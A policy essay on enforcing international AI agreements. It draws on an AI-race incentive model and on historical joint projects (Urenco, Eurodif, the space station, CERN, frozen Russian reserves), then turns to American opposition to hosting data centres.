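Public-goods games have no prize for finishing first. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds one in a computer model of 100 AI developers who race in pairs. Careful developers pay for safety work and move one step per round, while careless ones skip it and move faster, for example 1.5 steps. The first to complete 100 steps wins the prize, and two that finish together share it. A careless winner may have a disaster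 and lose everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy those who do better, so successful strategies spread.

The table shows each developer's average gain per round from a prize of 10,000. It leaves out the much smaller sums that developers earn and spend during the race.

| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | One careless, one careful | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 and 0 | Carelessness, which leaves developers better off |
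| 60% | 50 each | 30 each | 60 and 0 | Carelessness, although developers would gain more from care |
| 90% | 50 each | 7.5 each | 15 and 0 | Care |

If a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, developers as a group do better by being careful once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/s. But care spreads by itself only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would gain from care.

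Responding to a careless rival by becoming careless too does not help in this model. A developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so the one that was careless from the start keeps its lead and wins the whole prize. Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar conclusion about cheaters whose rivals never catch up.

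Han and colleagues therefore test incentives that change how fast developers move. A careful developer can slow a careless rival, perhaps by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but this also slows the careful developer. Or it can give up some of its own speed to help another careful developer move faster, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff.

At any risk between 33% and 78%, careful developers gain an advantage over careless ones by using penalties strong enough to stop both sides. Weaker penalties help in part of this range, and they work best when they harm the user little and the target a lot. But carelessness can return, because once everyone is careful, developers who would never punish anyone do just as well as those who would. These non-punishers can then spread until careless developers would face few penalties.

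Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. Suppose a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by 3. Developers who give rewards then gain an advantage over careless ones once the risk exceeds 44%, instead of 78%. Givers stay rare because careful developers who accept rewards without giving any do even better, but the givers make it easier for careful development to spread.

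If the risk is below 33%, strong penalties that are easy to impose can do harm by suppressing fast development that would have left developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards do not have this effect. They therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

This recommendation is based only on the developers' own gains and losses. In the model, a careless developer loses its winnings in a disaster, but its rival and the public are not harmed. If an AI accident could hurt other countries, taking care would be better for the world even at a risk well below 33%, and some of the penalties that look like over-regulation would be justified. Governments that disagree about the risk would also disagree about which penalties do harm.

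The results barely change if careless developers sometimes get caught and lose a round's income, because that income is tiny compared with the prize. If real races are similar, a fine would do much less to enforce an AI agreement than a cut in computing power that slows the cheater down.

A simulation like this one can show which incentives could work under its assumptions, but the 33% and 78% limits are not estimates for real AI. The simulation has 100 developers who copy successful strategies over many races, whereas the United States and China may have only one race and no one to copy. They might also change course as their positions in the race change. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs were described earlier, reports such an effect in its title.

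### What officials could test at a table

Tabletop exercises can include the politics that simple games omit. Participants play governments and companies in an invented crisis, and the organisers tell them the consequences of their decisions. Officials could see how a delegation argues over an ambiguous warning, or whether a government maintains its threat to withhold chips when the companies that sell them object. An exercise might also expose a gap in a draft. If two teams could not agree on whether an event counted as an "incident", their governments would know to define the term before opening the channel.

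An exercise is weaker evidence of how long an agreement would last. The organisers decide how soon inspectors find a hidden cluster and how much of a lead a secret training run brings, and those assumptions largely determine whether a team gains by cheating. Players also know they will not lose a war or an election if they choose badly. A team might therefore keep a promise to please the organisers, or break one to make the game more exciting.

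Organisers could learn more by repeating a scenario with one change, such as a refundable deposit or a shorter detection lag. They would need many sessions to separate the effect of the change from the effect of the participants' personalities. Barrett and Dannenberg used 20 groups for each version of a card game, and it would be hard to recruit enough serving officials for that many sessions.

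## Did past joint projects hold their members?

Governments have already tried arrangements roughly like these. Since 1970 they have enriched uranium together, built a space station, shared a particle collider and kept their savings in one another's financial centres, and some of the partners have since become enemies. The projects that lasted were those in which the partners kept needing each other's work. Keeping money abroad did much less to bind governments. None of these ties stopped a government from doing something it badly wanted to do elsewhere.

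### Urenco and the Brazilian contract

Urenco enriches uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created it under the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. The IAEA's 2005 expert report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, describes the main motive as commercial. Each country was developing gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes, but none could expect to produce fuel alone at a competitive cost.

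The treaty (UK government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971) gives each country the right to an equal stake and one vote on a committee that decides unanimously. Exports, transfers of know-how to other countries and the site of every major plant need the committee's approval. Members may not exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. No member could give notice of withdrawal until the treaty had been in force for ten years, and the notice period is a year, so none could leave before July 1982.

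The treaty leaves the terms of exit to be negotiated when a country leaves. That country would still have to protect the partners' secrets and accept safeguards against weapons use. But the exit article does not extend the ban on independent projects, so the country could probably compete with its former partners. It would mainly lose its say over their plants and exports, and their help in paying for better machines.

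The partners soon disagreed about both technology and money, but they relaxed the terms of the project and stayed in it. They had planned to develop a single centrifuge, but each had already invested heavily in its own design, and in 1974 they agreed that each could continue separately. They had also planned to split the cost of every plant equally. By the mid-1970s the country that wanted a plant paid two-thirds of the cost, and later 90%. All the plants eventually came back under single ownership.

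A contract to fuel Brazilian reactors was a harder test. The Dutch parliament wanted stricter control of the plutonium that Brazil could extract from the used fuel, and the Netherlands had a formal veto over the exports. In the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978), analysts judged that the Dutch had little leverage because Britain and West Germany were willing to supply Brazil anyway. Some West German businessmen wanted an excuse to push the Dutch out and build a plant at Gronau, in West Germany. The analysts thought Britain and West Germany would probably go ahead without the Dutch, even if that destroyed the consortium.

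The consortium survived. Tony Benn, the British energy secretary, told Parliament in March 1978 that there was no need for a veto (Hansard (1978)). Brazil had agreed to store any plutonium under international rules or, if none existed by then, on terms to be settled with all three governments. This was close to the deal the Dutch parliament had rejected. In September, the Dutch government exchanged notes with Brazil on safeguards (Tractatenblad (1978)). By February 1979, the three governments had agreed to expand the Dutch and British plants and to set up a German company that would eventually build a plant at Gronau (Hansard (1979)).

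The Germans therefore got their plant without breaking up the partnership, and the Dutch kept their share of the business. The Dutch seem to have gained little from their veto, because their partners could threaten to go on without them. A small member of an AI project might also gain little from a formal veto, for the same reason.

Ownership of Urenco is still split among the same three countries, and the Dutch treaty database's entry, Verdragenbank's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*, shows no withdrawal. The latest strain is that the energy companies RWE and E.ON, which own the German third, reportedly want to sell it. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026), citing German newspapers, gives two reasons: Germany has given up nuclear power, and Urenco is doing more military work at Britain's request. E.ON's chief executive has said that the company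 could consider a sale only with the German government's consent, according to Käckenhoff and Hansen's *Medien* (2026).

The German government reportedly plans to buy the stake itself, though it has not confirmed this. Its draft budget for 2027 includes a new €4 billion item for energy holdings. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing Handelsblatt, reports that Britain asked Germany to act and that Germany wanted to prevent an American purchase. If these reports are right, the government would be paying billions to stay in a project that its own companies no longer value.

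### Iran's billion dollars in France

Eurodif, the other European enrichment consortium, had a single plant, at Tricastin in southern France. Its members financed the plant and received fuel in proportion to their investment, but France alone held the sensitive technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that only French law governed the plant, and that partners who could not see the technology had trouble judging decisions about it. The IAEA's experts warn that a state can change its own laws whenever it likes unless an international agreement prevents it.

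Iran joined Eurodif under the Shah. In February 1975 it agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed the repayment, according to the court findings in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran also took an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif by owning 40% of Sofidif, a company that held 25% of Eurodif, according to a 1977 American report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. That year Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

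None of this kept Iran in Eurodif. After the 1979 revolution, the new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The $1.18 billion the Shah had handed over was a reason to stay only if Iran still wanted what it had bought. Eurodif started production in 1979 and never delivered any fuel to Iran.

The money then gave the French side leverage over Iran. The French companies sued for damages and sought to freeze the loan repayments France owed Iran, in the case reported as *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (1982). Iran's leverage came from outside the project. French officials repeatedly said they hoped a settlement would lead Iran to help free French citizens held by pro-Iranian groups in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

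France repaid $330 million in November 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1986). In May 1987, Iran's parliament agreed to send the rest of the dispute to arbitration (MEES, *Financial and Banking News*, 1987). In 1991 the two sides were about to sign a settlement when Iran also asked for enriched uranium. France refused, and the talks stopped, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

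They settled at the end of that year. Iran got back $1.6 billion in total, and the French companies received compensation for their losses. If the total includes the 1986 payment, Iran earned about 3% a year on its loan, which was less than American inflation over the same period.

Iran did not get the uranium. France argued that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Iran was by then under Western sanctions. Iran still owned its indirect share in the plant, but the plant was on French soil, and the share did not get Iran any fuel once the French government had decided against delivery. Iranian officials have used the episode ever since to argue that the country must enrich uranium at home. Sofidif still exists, and the *Annual Activity Report 2025* of Orano, the French nuclear fuel group, lists it among the companies connected with the group.

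France could treat Iran this way because it no longer needed Iran once the plant was running. France would have been much more vulnerable if Iran had made a part the plant could not run without. Eurodif's other members had difficulties too. Italy had committed to taking and paying for 23% of the output, could not use that much, and tried to change the terms. But unlike Iran, Italy had no revolution, and the consortium went on to supply nearly 100 reactors around the world.

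### A space station that neither side can run alone

The International Space Station has no host state, because it is in orbit. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries share it, and its American and Russian segments depend on each other. The Russian segment has the main engines that maintain the station's altitude, and the American segment supplies most of the electricity. According to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), at least one American and one Russian must always be aboard to operate the two segments.

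Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained this arrangement more than its designers can have expected. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, publicly asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if the West blocked cooperation. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the project after 2024.

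Russia stayed, and that same year the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that each would always have someone aboard whichever country's spacecraft was flying. In 2023 the Russian government approved operations until 2028. In July 2026, Roscosmos agreed to continue until 2030, the date its partners had adopted several years earlier.

Russia treated arms control differently during the same war. It stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear weapons treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Russia gave up its own inspections in the United States in return, but it could do without American inspectors, whereas it could not run its half of the space station without the American half. The cases also differ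 because nuclear secrets matter more than research in orbit, but the same government made both choices within about a year.

The crew swaps may have helped because they created no debts. Each side provides a seat and gets one in return, which Keohane calls specific reciprocity. Neither side owes the other a large sum that a court could freeze, as happened with Iran's loan. If one side stops flying the other's crew, it loses its own seats almost at once.

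One drawback of dependence is that a partner that cannot easily leave has to accept how the other maintains its equipment. Air has been leaking for years from a tunnel in the Russian segment of the International Space Station, and NASA and Roscosmos disagree about how serious the problem is. In June 2026, five of the seven people aboard had to shelter in an American capsule while the other two prepared for repairs.

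Russia's need for the station also has an end date. TASS's *ISS partners decide to extend station operations until 2030* (2026) reports that Roscosmos plans to launch the first module of a purely Russian station in 2028. Roscosmos's director, Dmitry Bakanov, stressed that the new station's arrival should coincide with the end of the old one. The United States has also become less dependent on Russia. It paid Russia for seats during the nine years it had no crewed spacecraft, but it has launched its own crews since 2020, and American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit. As with Intelsat, members may have less reason to stay as they acquire alternatives, but the station's members all plan to stop using it at about the same time.

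### How CERN ended its work with Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia, a step NASA could not easily take. Russia was never a full member of CERN but had observer status. Under the agreement, Russian institutes worked on all four large experiments at CERN's main collider, contributed to its accelerators and ran some of the computing centres that process its data. The collider lies under the border between Switzerland and France, outside Russia's control.

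CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases*, 2024). It let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire rather than breaking it. The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave at least six months' notice. In June 2022 the CERN Council declared that it intended to let the agreement end (CERN Council, 2022). It confirmed the decision in December 2023 (CERN, 2023), and the agreement expired on 30 November 2024.

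CERN's break with Russia affected about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes, according to a CERN count reported in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024). Those institutes lost their place in experiments that no other laboratory can offer. CERN lost skilled people and Russian contributions, but the collider kept running. More than two years passed between the first declaration and the break, which gave other institutes time to take over Russian tasks. CERN made an exception for an international nuclear physics laboratory near Moscow.

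A chip club or a joint AI project could copy this method. When an agreement runs for a fixed term and either side can stop renewal by giving notice, the members can remove a partner without proving a breach or winning a lawsuit. Five-year terms would be far too long for AI, though, because a partner that expected to lose access in 29 months would have time to copy whatever it could reach.

CERN could expel Russia without much harm to itself, partly because Russia mattered so little to it, and the expulsion achieved correspondingly little. The Council cited the continuing invasion as its reason for ending the agreement, but the war went on. Losing access to a collider hurt Russian physicists, but it was very unlikely to decide the war.

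### Why Belgium would not spend Russia's reserves

Russia had far more at stake in Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities and cash for banks and governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU and the G7 countries froze roughly €300 billion of Russian state assets, most of it in Belgium. Having so much valuable property within its opponents' reach had not been enough to deter Russia from invading.

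Russia's €300 billion in frozen reserves failed as a deterrent for at least two reasons. Russia had never pledged the reserves as security for its good behaviour, and Western governments had not made clear beforehand that they would freeze them. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions had imagined such a step. He had an interest in sounding wronged, but the surprise is plausible. If the Kremlin had put the chance of a freeze at one in five, its expected loss would have been €60 billion, and less if it thought it would eventually get the money back. It may also have wanted Ukraine more than the money.

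The EU then had to decide what to do with the money, and Belgium, where the assets were held, objected most. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to lend Ukraine around €140 billion against the frozen assets. Ukraine would have repaid the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, called this the worst of the options and said it was unacceptable to "leave us alone facing the risks", according to TRT World's *Belgium rejects EU's plan to use frozen Russian assets for Ukraine* (2025).

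Those risks were large for a country of Belgium's size. The Russian assets at Euroclear equal about a third of Belgium's annual economic output, so a court order to repay them could have overwhelmed its public finances. Russia might retaliate against Euroclear or other Belgian companies. Other countries' central banks might also move their money out of Brussels if they no longer thought it was safe there. Belgium wanted its partners to share these risks, and it did not think they had promised enough.

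Some of Belgium's partners suspected it of a financial motive. Belgium taxes the income that Euroclear earns on the frozen assets, and *EU suspects Belgium of appropriating proceeds from Russian assets frozen in Euroclear* (2025), citing Politico, puts the revenue at €1.7 billion in 2024. The Belgian government replied that it had earmarked all of the tax for Ukraine. Whatever its motives, Belgium, as host, had reasons to keep the assets where they were that its partners did not share. EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead, and to keep the assets frozen indefinitely.

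Williamson worried that a party holding another's assets as a hostage would be too eager to keep them. Belgium was instead too reluctant to use the assets it held, because its financial centre depends on a reputation for returning assets to their owners. That reluctance somewhat reassures anyone who places assets abroad, but it also makes the threat of losing them a weaker deterrent.

By late 2026 the EU had spent some of the income from Russian state assets but none of the principal. Euroclear held €204 billion of these assets in September. It had passed about €8 billion of earnings to the EU since July 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). Euroclear's direct costs from sanctions and Russian countermeasures were €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, including €162 million that it set aside for claims in Russian courts.

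The largest claim comes from Russia's central bank. On 15 May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the bank 18.2 trillion roubles, or about $225 billion at the exchange rate used in Soha's *Uỷ ban châu Âu tiết lộ số tiền thu về* (2026). Euroclear has since lost two appeals there. The judgment has no force in the EU, but Russia could try to collect in countries such as China, Kazakhstan or the UAE, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026).

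On 18 November the Commission proposed to lend Ukraine up to €45 billion more, and reserved the right to use the Russian assets for repayment. Governments and the European Parliament still had to approve the loan. Russia threatened "painful tit-for-tat measures". A Euroclear director told the Parliament the day after the proposal that nobody had yet shown how to protect financial institutions from the risks (Kyiv Independent, *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*, 2026).

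The West froze Russia's reserves within days, but more than four years later it had not agreed to take them. Denying an owner the use of its property was much easier than taking it. For AI, this favours a kill switch, which only has to stop the machines, over a plan for the partners to seize a data centre and run it themselves. The freeze also gives Russia a reason to negotiate, but only while it has some hope of getting the money back. If the EU spends the reserves to help Ukraine, Russia will lose that reason to negotiate.

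### Does need hold partners better than money?

The table compares the five cases. Euroclear is the odd one out, because the reserves were a deposit and never a joint project.

| Case | What the partners shared | Where it stood | What leaving would cost | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Centrifuge technology, plants and profits | In each member's territory, and later also in the United States | A say over the other plants, and shared development costs | Members changed the terms and stayed |
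| Eurodif | Money and fuel, but not technology | France | Fuel, and access to money already lent | Iran left, then waited until 1991 for full repayment |
| Space station | Two segments that need each other | Orbit | The use of the whole station | Russia threatened to leave and stayed |
| CERN and Russia | Research, equipment and computing | Switzerland and France | Access to the experiments | CERN let the agreement lapse |
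| Russian reserves | Nothing; Russia deposited assets | Mostly Belgium | Access to the assets after a freeze | Russia invaded and lost the use of them |

Mutual technical need kept partners in these projects better than money did, probably because money is useful to whoever holds it and a lender has nothing more to withhold once it has paid. France could finish the plant with Iran's loan and then dispute the loan for 12 years. A working segment of a space station, by contrast, is worth little to a partner that cannot operate it, and the segment's owner can withdraw cooperation at any time.

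Joint projects hold their members less firmly when the need is one-sided. Russian physicists needed CERN's collider more than CERN needed them, so CERN could end the arrangement when it chose. The Dutch were in a similar position over Brazil, because their partners were willing to supply Brazil without them. Being hard to replace protects a member much better than having a vote or owning shares.

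But mutual need also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because the more the partners need each other, the more they lose by expelling a cheater. NASA kept working with Roscosmos through the war in Ukraine because it had to, whereas CERN could punish Russia because it could manage without it. Like the reserves, the space station therefore kept its partners together without restraining what either did on Earth.

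How useful a joint project would be to an AI agreement depends on which promise it is meant to protect. Mutual need might keep the project going through a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs. But the project would be a poor means of punishing a secret training run if the other members had to stop their own work to punish the cheater. They would do better with a penalty they could apply in small amounts, such as temporarily reducing one member's computing time.

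### The partners who were friends already

Five cases cannot prove much, and governments did not choose their partners at random. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were allies with similar technology when they founded Urenco, and they would probably have cooperated on something else if not on uranium. Their long partnership may reflect good relations more than a good treaty. The table also omits the many projects that governments never started because they distrusted each other, and those are the ones most like an AI project between the United States and China.

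The best evidence comes from shocks that the founders had not foreseen. France and Iran did not expect the Shah to fall when they agreed the Eurodif loan, and the Americans and Russians combined their space station projects in the 1990s, when they expected relations to improve. In both cases the friendship ended while the project remained, so we can see whether the project alone was enough to keep the partner in. It was enough for Russia but not for Iran. These two cases differ in much besides technical need, including that Iran had a revolution and Russia did not.

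Urenco has never faced such a shock. Its members quarrelled about Brazil but remained allies with a shared defence throughout. The IAEA's experts also note that neither enrichment consortium was set up specifically to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although both helped to do so. Their members wanted cheap, reliable fuel and accepted restraint as part of the deal.

The space station shows that selection begins with the choice of partners. China is not a partner, and since 2011 American law has largely barred NASA from working directly with Chinese organisations. The United States built its strongest technical dependence with Russia, a former enemy that it expected to become a friend, and excluded the country that now matters most for AI. In a joint AI project, the United States and China would have to become dependent on each other at a time when each is spending heavily to reduce that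 dependence.

### When one member can take a copy

Members also stayed in these older projects because they kept needing what the projects provided. Reactors use up their fuel, so a country has to buy more. A space station needs fresh supplies and crews every few months, and a collider produces new data only while it runs. No member could take home a copy of the output and never need its partners again.

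Urenco's centrifuge technology was easier to copy than the fuel it produced. The partner countries had strict secrecy rules from the beginning, but in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch company that did work for the project, took centrifuge designs home. Pakistan used them to build a nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's experts conclude that, in general, the more access participants have to sensitive technology, the greater the risk that it spreads.

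Eurodif avoided that risk by keeping the technology under French control. Iran therefore had no technology to take when it left, but it also had nothing to fall back on when France refused to deliver enriched uranium. A joint AI project faces a harder version of the same choice. Letting members inspect the model closely enough to trust it may also let some of their engineers steal it, but if only the host can see the model, the other members will have nothing to fall back on if the host cuts them off.

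Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to build and master its centrifuges. The leading members of an AI project would already have plenty of chips, so they could run a copied model at once. They might stop needing the other members once training ended, so the project would be most fragile just when it had succeeded.

Members could still need each other after that if progress continued, because last year's model would soon be out of date. Access to the next version is the nearest equivalent to reactor fuel, and it would reward those who stayed. This works only while building the next version takes a joint effort. If a model could do most AI research by itself, whoever copied it could develop the successor alone, and the partners could supply only chips and electricity.

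## What happens to enforcement when hosting is politically contested?

An agreement that relies on shared or exchanged sites needs hosts that will accept data centres and keep accepting them. Neither is certain once hosting has become an election issue. In November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns rejected data centres, and President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build them abroad.

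A dispute over hosting can weaken an agreement in four ways. The data centres may all end up in one country, leaving its partners with nothing they could withhold if it broke the agreement. A host may withdraw a site it has promised. It may also use its voters' anger to demand better terms from partners who have already paid. Finally, while the dispute delays construction, the partners lack the stake in the project that was supposed to keep them in the agreement.

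### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam explains how domestic politics can undo a treaty. He describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which leaders negotiate with each other and each must also get the result approved at home. Putnam calls this approval ratification, which includes informal consent as well as votes in parliament. A country's win-set is the range of deals that could win approval there, so two governments can agree only on a deal that lies in both win-sets.

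In 1991 the Philippine government agreed to let the US Navy keep its base at Subic Bay for another ten years. But the treaty needed the approval of the Philippine Senate, where twelve of the 23 senators voted against it. The Americans left the following year.

Putnam calls this kind of failure involuntary defection, because the government cannot get its promise approved at home. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its promise because it gains by doing so. Expulsion, lost deposits and the other penalties discussed so far work by changing what a government wants to do, but they have little effect on voters who would never feel them. If the United States promised its partners a data centre in an Ohio town and the town then banned it, cutting the American share of computing time would punish the federal government for the town's decision.

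The partners might also misjudge which kind of defection they were facing. Putnam points out that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can claim that voters at home would never accept less. A government that no longer wanted to host could quietly encourage the opposition and then blame it.

### A tax on data centres abroad

At a White House press conference on 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said he would put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Otherwise, he said, "China will take all of them". He singled out a planned data centre in Finland, which he said his administration would not allow (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). Trump did not name the company, but Google had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland. He admitted he had not yet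 told his officials about the tax.

Trump probably cannot impose the tax alone. The constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Trump named no law that delegates that power to him. International Business Times UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) adds that tariffs generally apply to imported goods, and a building in Finland is not an imported good. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. To pass a new law, Trump would need Democratic votes, since Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

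Export controls might be an easier route. Exporters already need licences to send advanced chips to about 45 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the government could lengthen the list or refuse more licences. The government had announced neither step in response to Trump's remarks. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found no such policy in the White House's releases that day, and The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) still described the tax as a threat on 26 November.

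If the tax did come into force, it would weaken the partners' leverage over the United States. American machines in Finland, Australia or Abu Dhabi are among the few American assets that other governments could seize. If companies moved them home, the United States would have less to lose by breaking a promise, while it could still seize Emirati investments in American data centres.

The effect on a joint project could be large. In the earlier example, staying in the project was worth 52 to the United States, while a successful seizure was worth 60 with more of the project abroad and 80 with less. Bringing machines home raises the net gain from a successful seizure from 8 to 28, and a kill switch would need to work 47% of the time instead of 20%.

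Companies have reasons to resist. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, cites a colleague who observed that even firms that build in the United States often need sites elsewhere for reliability, speed and compliance with laws on where data must stay. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, similarly said after Trump's remarks that infrastructure in a single country is vulnerable.

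It is also unclear whether the tax would apply to companies that rent data centre space. According to Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat*, an industry group says that firms that rent out space own 87% of Australia's capacity. Their tenants often own the servers they install, so if the tax spared those tenants, valuable American property would still be in Australia.

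Even without a law, the threat shows hosts that they could suddenly lose access to American infrastructure. The head of the Australian Computer Society told Information Age, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." The National suggests that the threat could speed up home-grown AI development in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. That would give both countries better alternatives to American infrastructure, although they still depend on American chips. Trump also said that the United States would join a new AI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", which gives little reason to think he would put half of a joint project's machines abroad.

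### What American voters decided

Keeping data centres in the United States requires communities willing to host them. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in a Gallup poll from May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. A differently worded question in Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) also drew a mostly negative response, with 60% saying they would be not too or not at all comfortable with a new data centre nearby and 7% saying they would be very or extremely comfortable.

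The share of people who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. People who lived near a data centre held similar views to those who did not, so there is little sign that communities come to like them once they open.

These numbers give politicians a reason not to promise sites. In the autumn, Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans disliked leaders who supported building data centres locally, while 9% liked them. Among Republicans, the figures were 49% and 12%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterms, though not the most important issue. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic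 candidates, even after allowing for party loyalty. Its survey of 1,000 people cannot show how many votes the issue changed.

Local voters also favoured limits on data centres, in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and defeated 13 measures in favour of them. Nine of the 40 results had no legal force. Opponents also tend to organise such votes where they expect to win, so the ballots alone would exaggerate opposition nationally, but the polls show it too. There are more than 500 local moratoria across the country, according to *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

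Some of these votes reversed officials' decisions. In February, Wilmington in Ohio rezoned for industry more than 500 acres beside a proposed data-centre campus, and in November its voters undid all four zoning changes, each with at least 79% of the vote. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also describes Ashville, where 82% rejected the terms the village had agreed with a developer. In Piqua, voters removed the mayor and two other commissioners who had approved a Meta project a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

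A joint project that wanted a site in one of these towns would have to win the same votes, even though they were not about an international agreement. Many of the bans apply only to data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. A 25-megawatt site could hold roughly 17,000 H100s, if each needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. These chips would take nearly two years to perform the 10^27 operations at which MacAskill's draft treaty would restrict outside training, but they could exceed the 10^24 limit in the stricter draft by Scher and colleagues within a day.

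A cap of 25 megawatts would therefore block a joint frontier project but not forbidden training runs. It might even make those runs harder to find. If developers split a one-gigawatt cluster into 25-megawatt sites, inspectors would have 40 places to visit instead of one, though developers may prefer to look for towns without caps.

### What is a revocable site worth?

Suppose a member of an AI project gets computing power worth 10 a year from a site in another country, and loses it if it leaves the project. With next year weighted at 0.9, as before, a permanent site is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. If the host has a 15% chance of revoking access each year, next year's benefit has an 85% chance of arriving, and the site is worth 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85), or about 43.

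If the member could gain 60 by leaving, it would stay if the site was secure but leave if the site was this insecure. The risk of revocation would be enough to make it leave, even if the host never revoked anything. The member would stay only if the yearly chance of revocation was below about 7.4%.

| Site | Value to the member | Does it outweigh a gain of 60 from leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| Open and secure | 100 | Yes |
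| Open, 5% yearly chance of revocation | 69 | Yes |
| Open, 15% yearly chance of revocation | 43 | No |
| Secure, but opens in five years | 59 | No |
| Opens in three years, 15% yearly chance of revocation until then | 45 | No |

The last row is closest to the situation in the United States, where the danger is greatest before construction. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) explains that state law often protects approvals a developer already holds, and WVXU expects projects with permits in Ohio to go ahead largely as planned. In this example, a site is worth 77 once it has survived its first two years and 100 on the day it opens. The member is therefore most tempted to leave at the beginning, when it has the least to lose.

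These legal protections stop a town from reversing its decision, but they were not designed to stop a national government from seizing the machines. They also would not help a partner still waiting for a site permit.

### A host can blame its voters

Communities have begun to charge for their consent to data centres. Trump encourages this, telling Americans to make data-centre companies "pay your community". One developer has offered $10,000 per household if a project gets approval, and New York State has recommended that municipalities ask for $1 million of community investment per megawatt, according to Tom's Hardware. That investment would add about 8–12% to the cost of building an American data centre, based on construction costs quoted in the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper.

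Partners may end up paying a host more than they agreed before construction. Once they have invested in the data centre, a host whose voters are angry has a believable excuse for reopening the deal. It can argue that its voters will accept only a narrow range of terms, which Putnam calls a small win-set, and that the partners must therefore pay more.

In 2009, Kyrgyzstan's parliament voted to close the American air base at Manas, which supplied the war in Afghanistan. A few months later, the government let the Americans stay but raised the annual rent from about $17 million to $60 million. The United States could have left, but it had no equally good base nearby.

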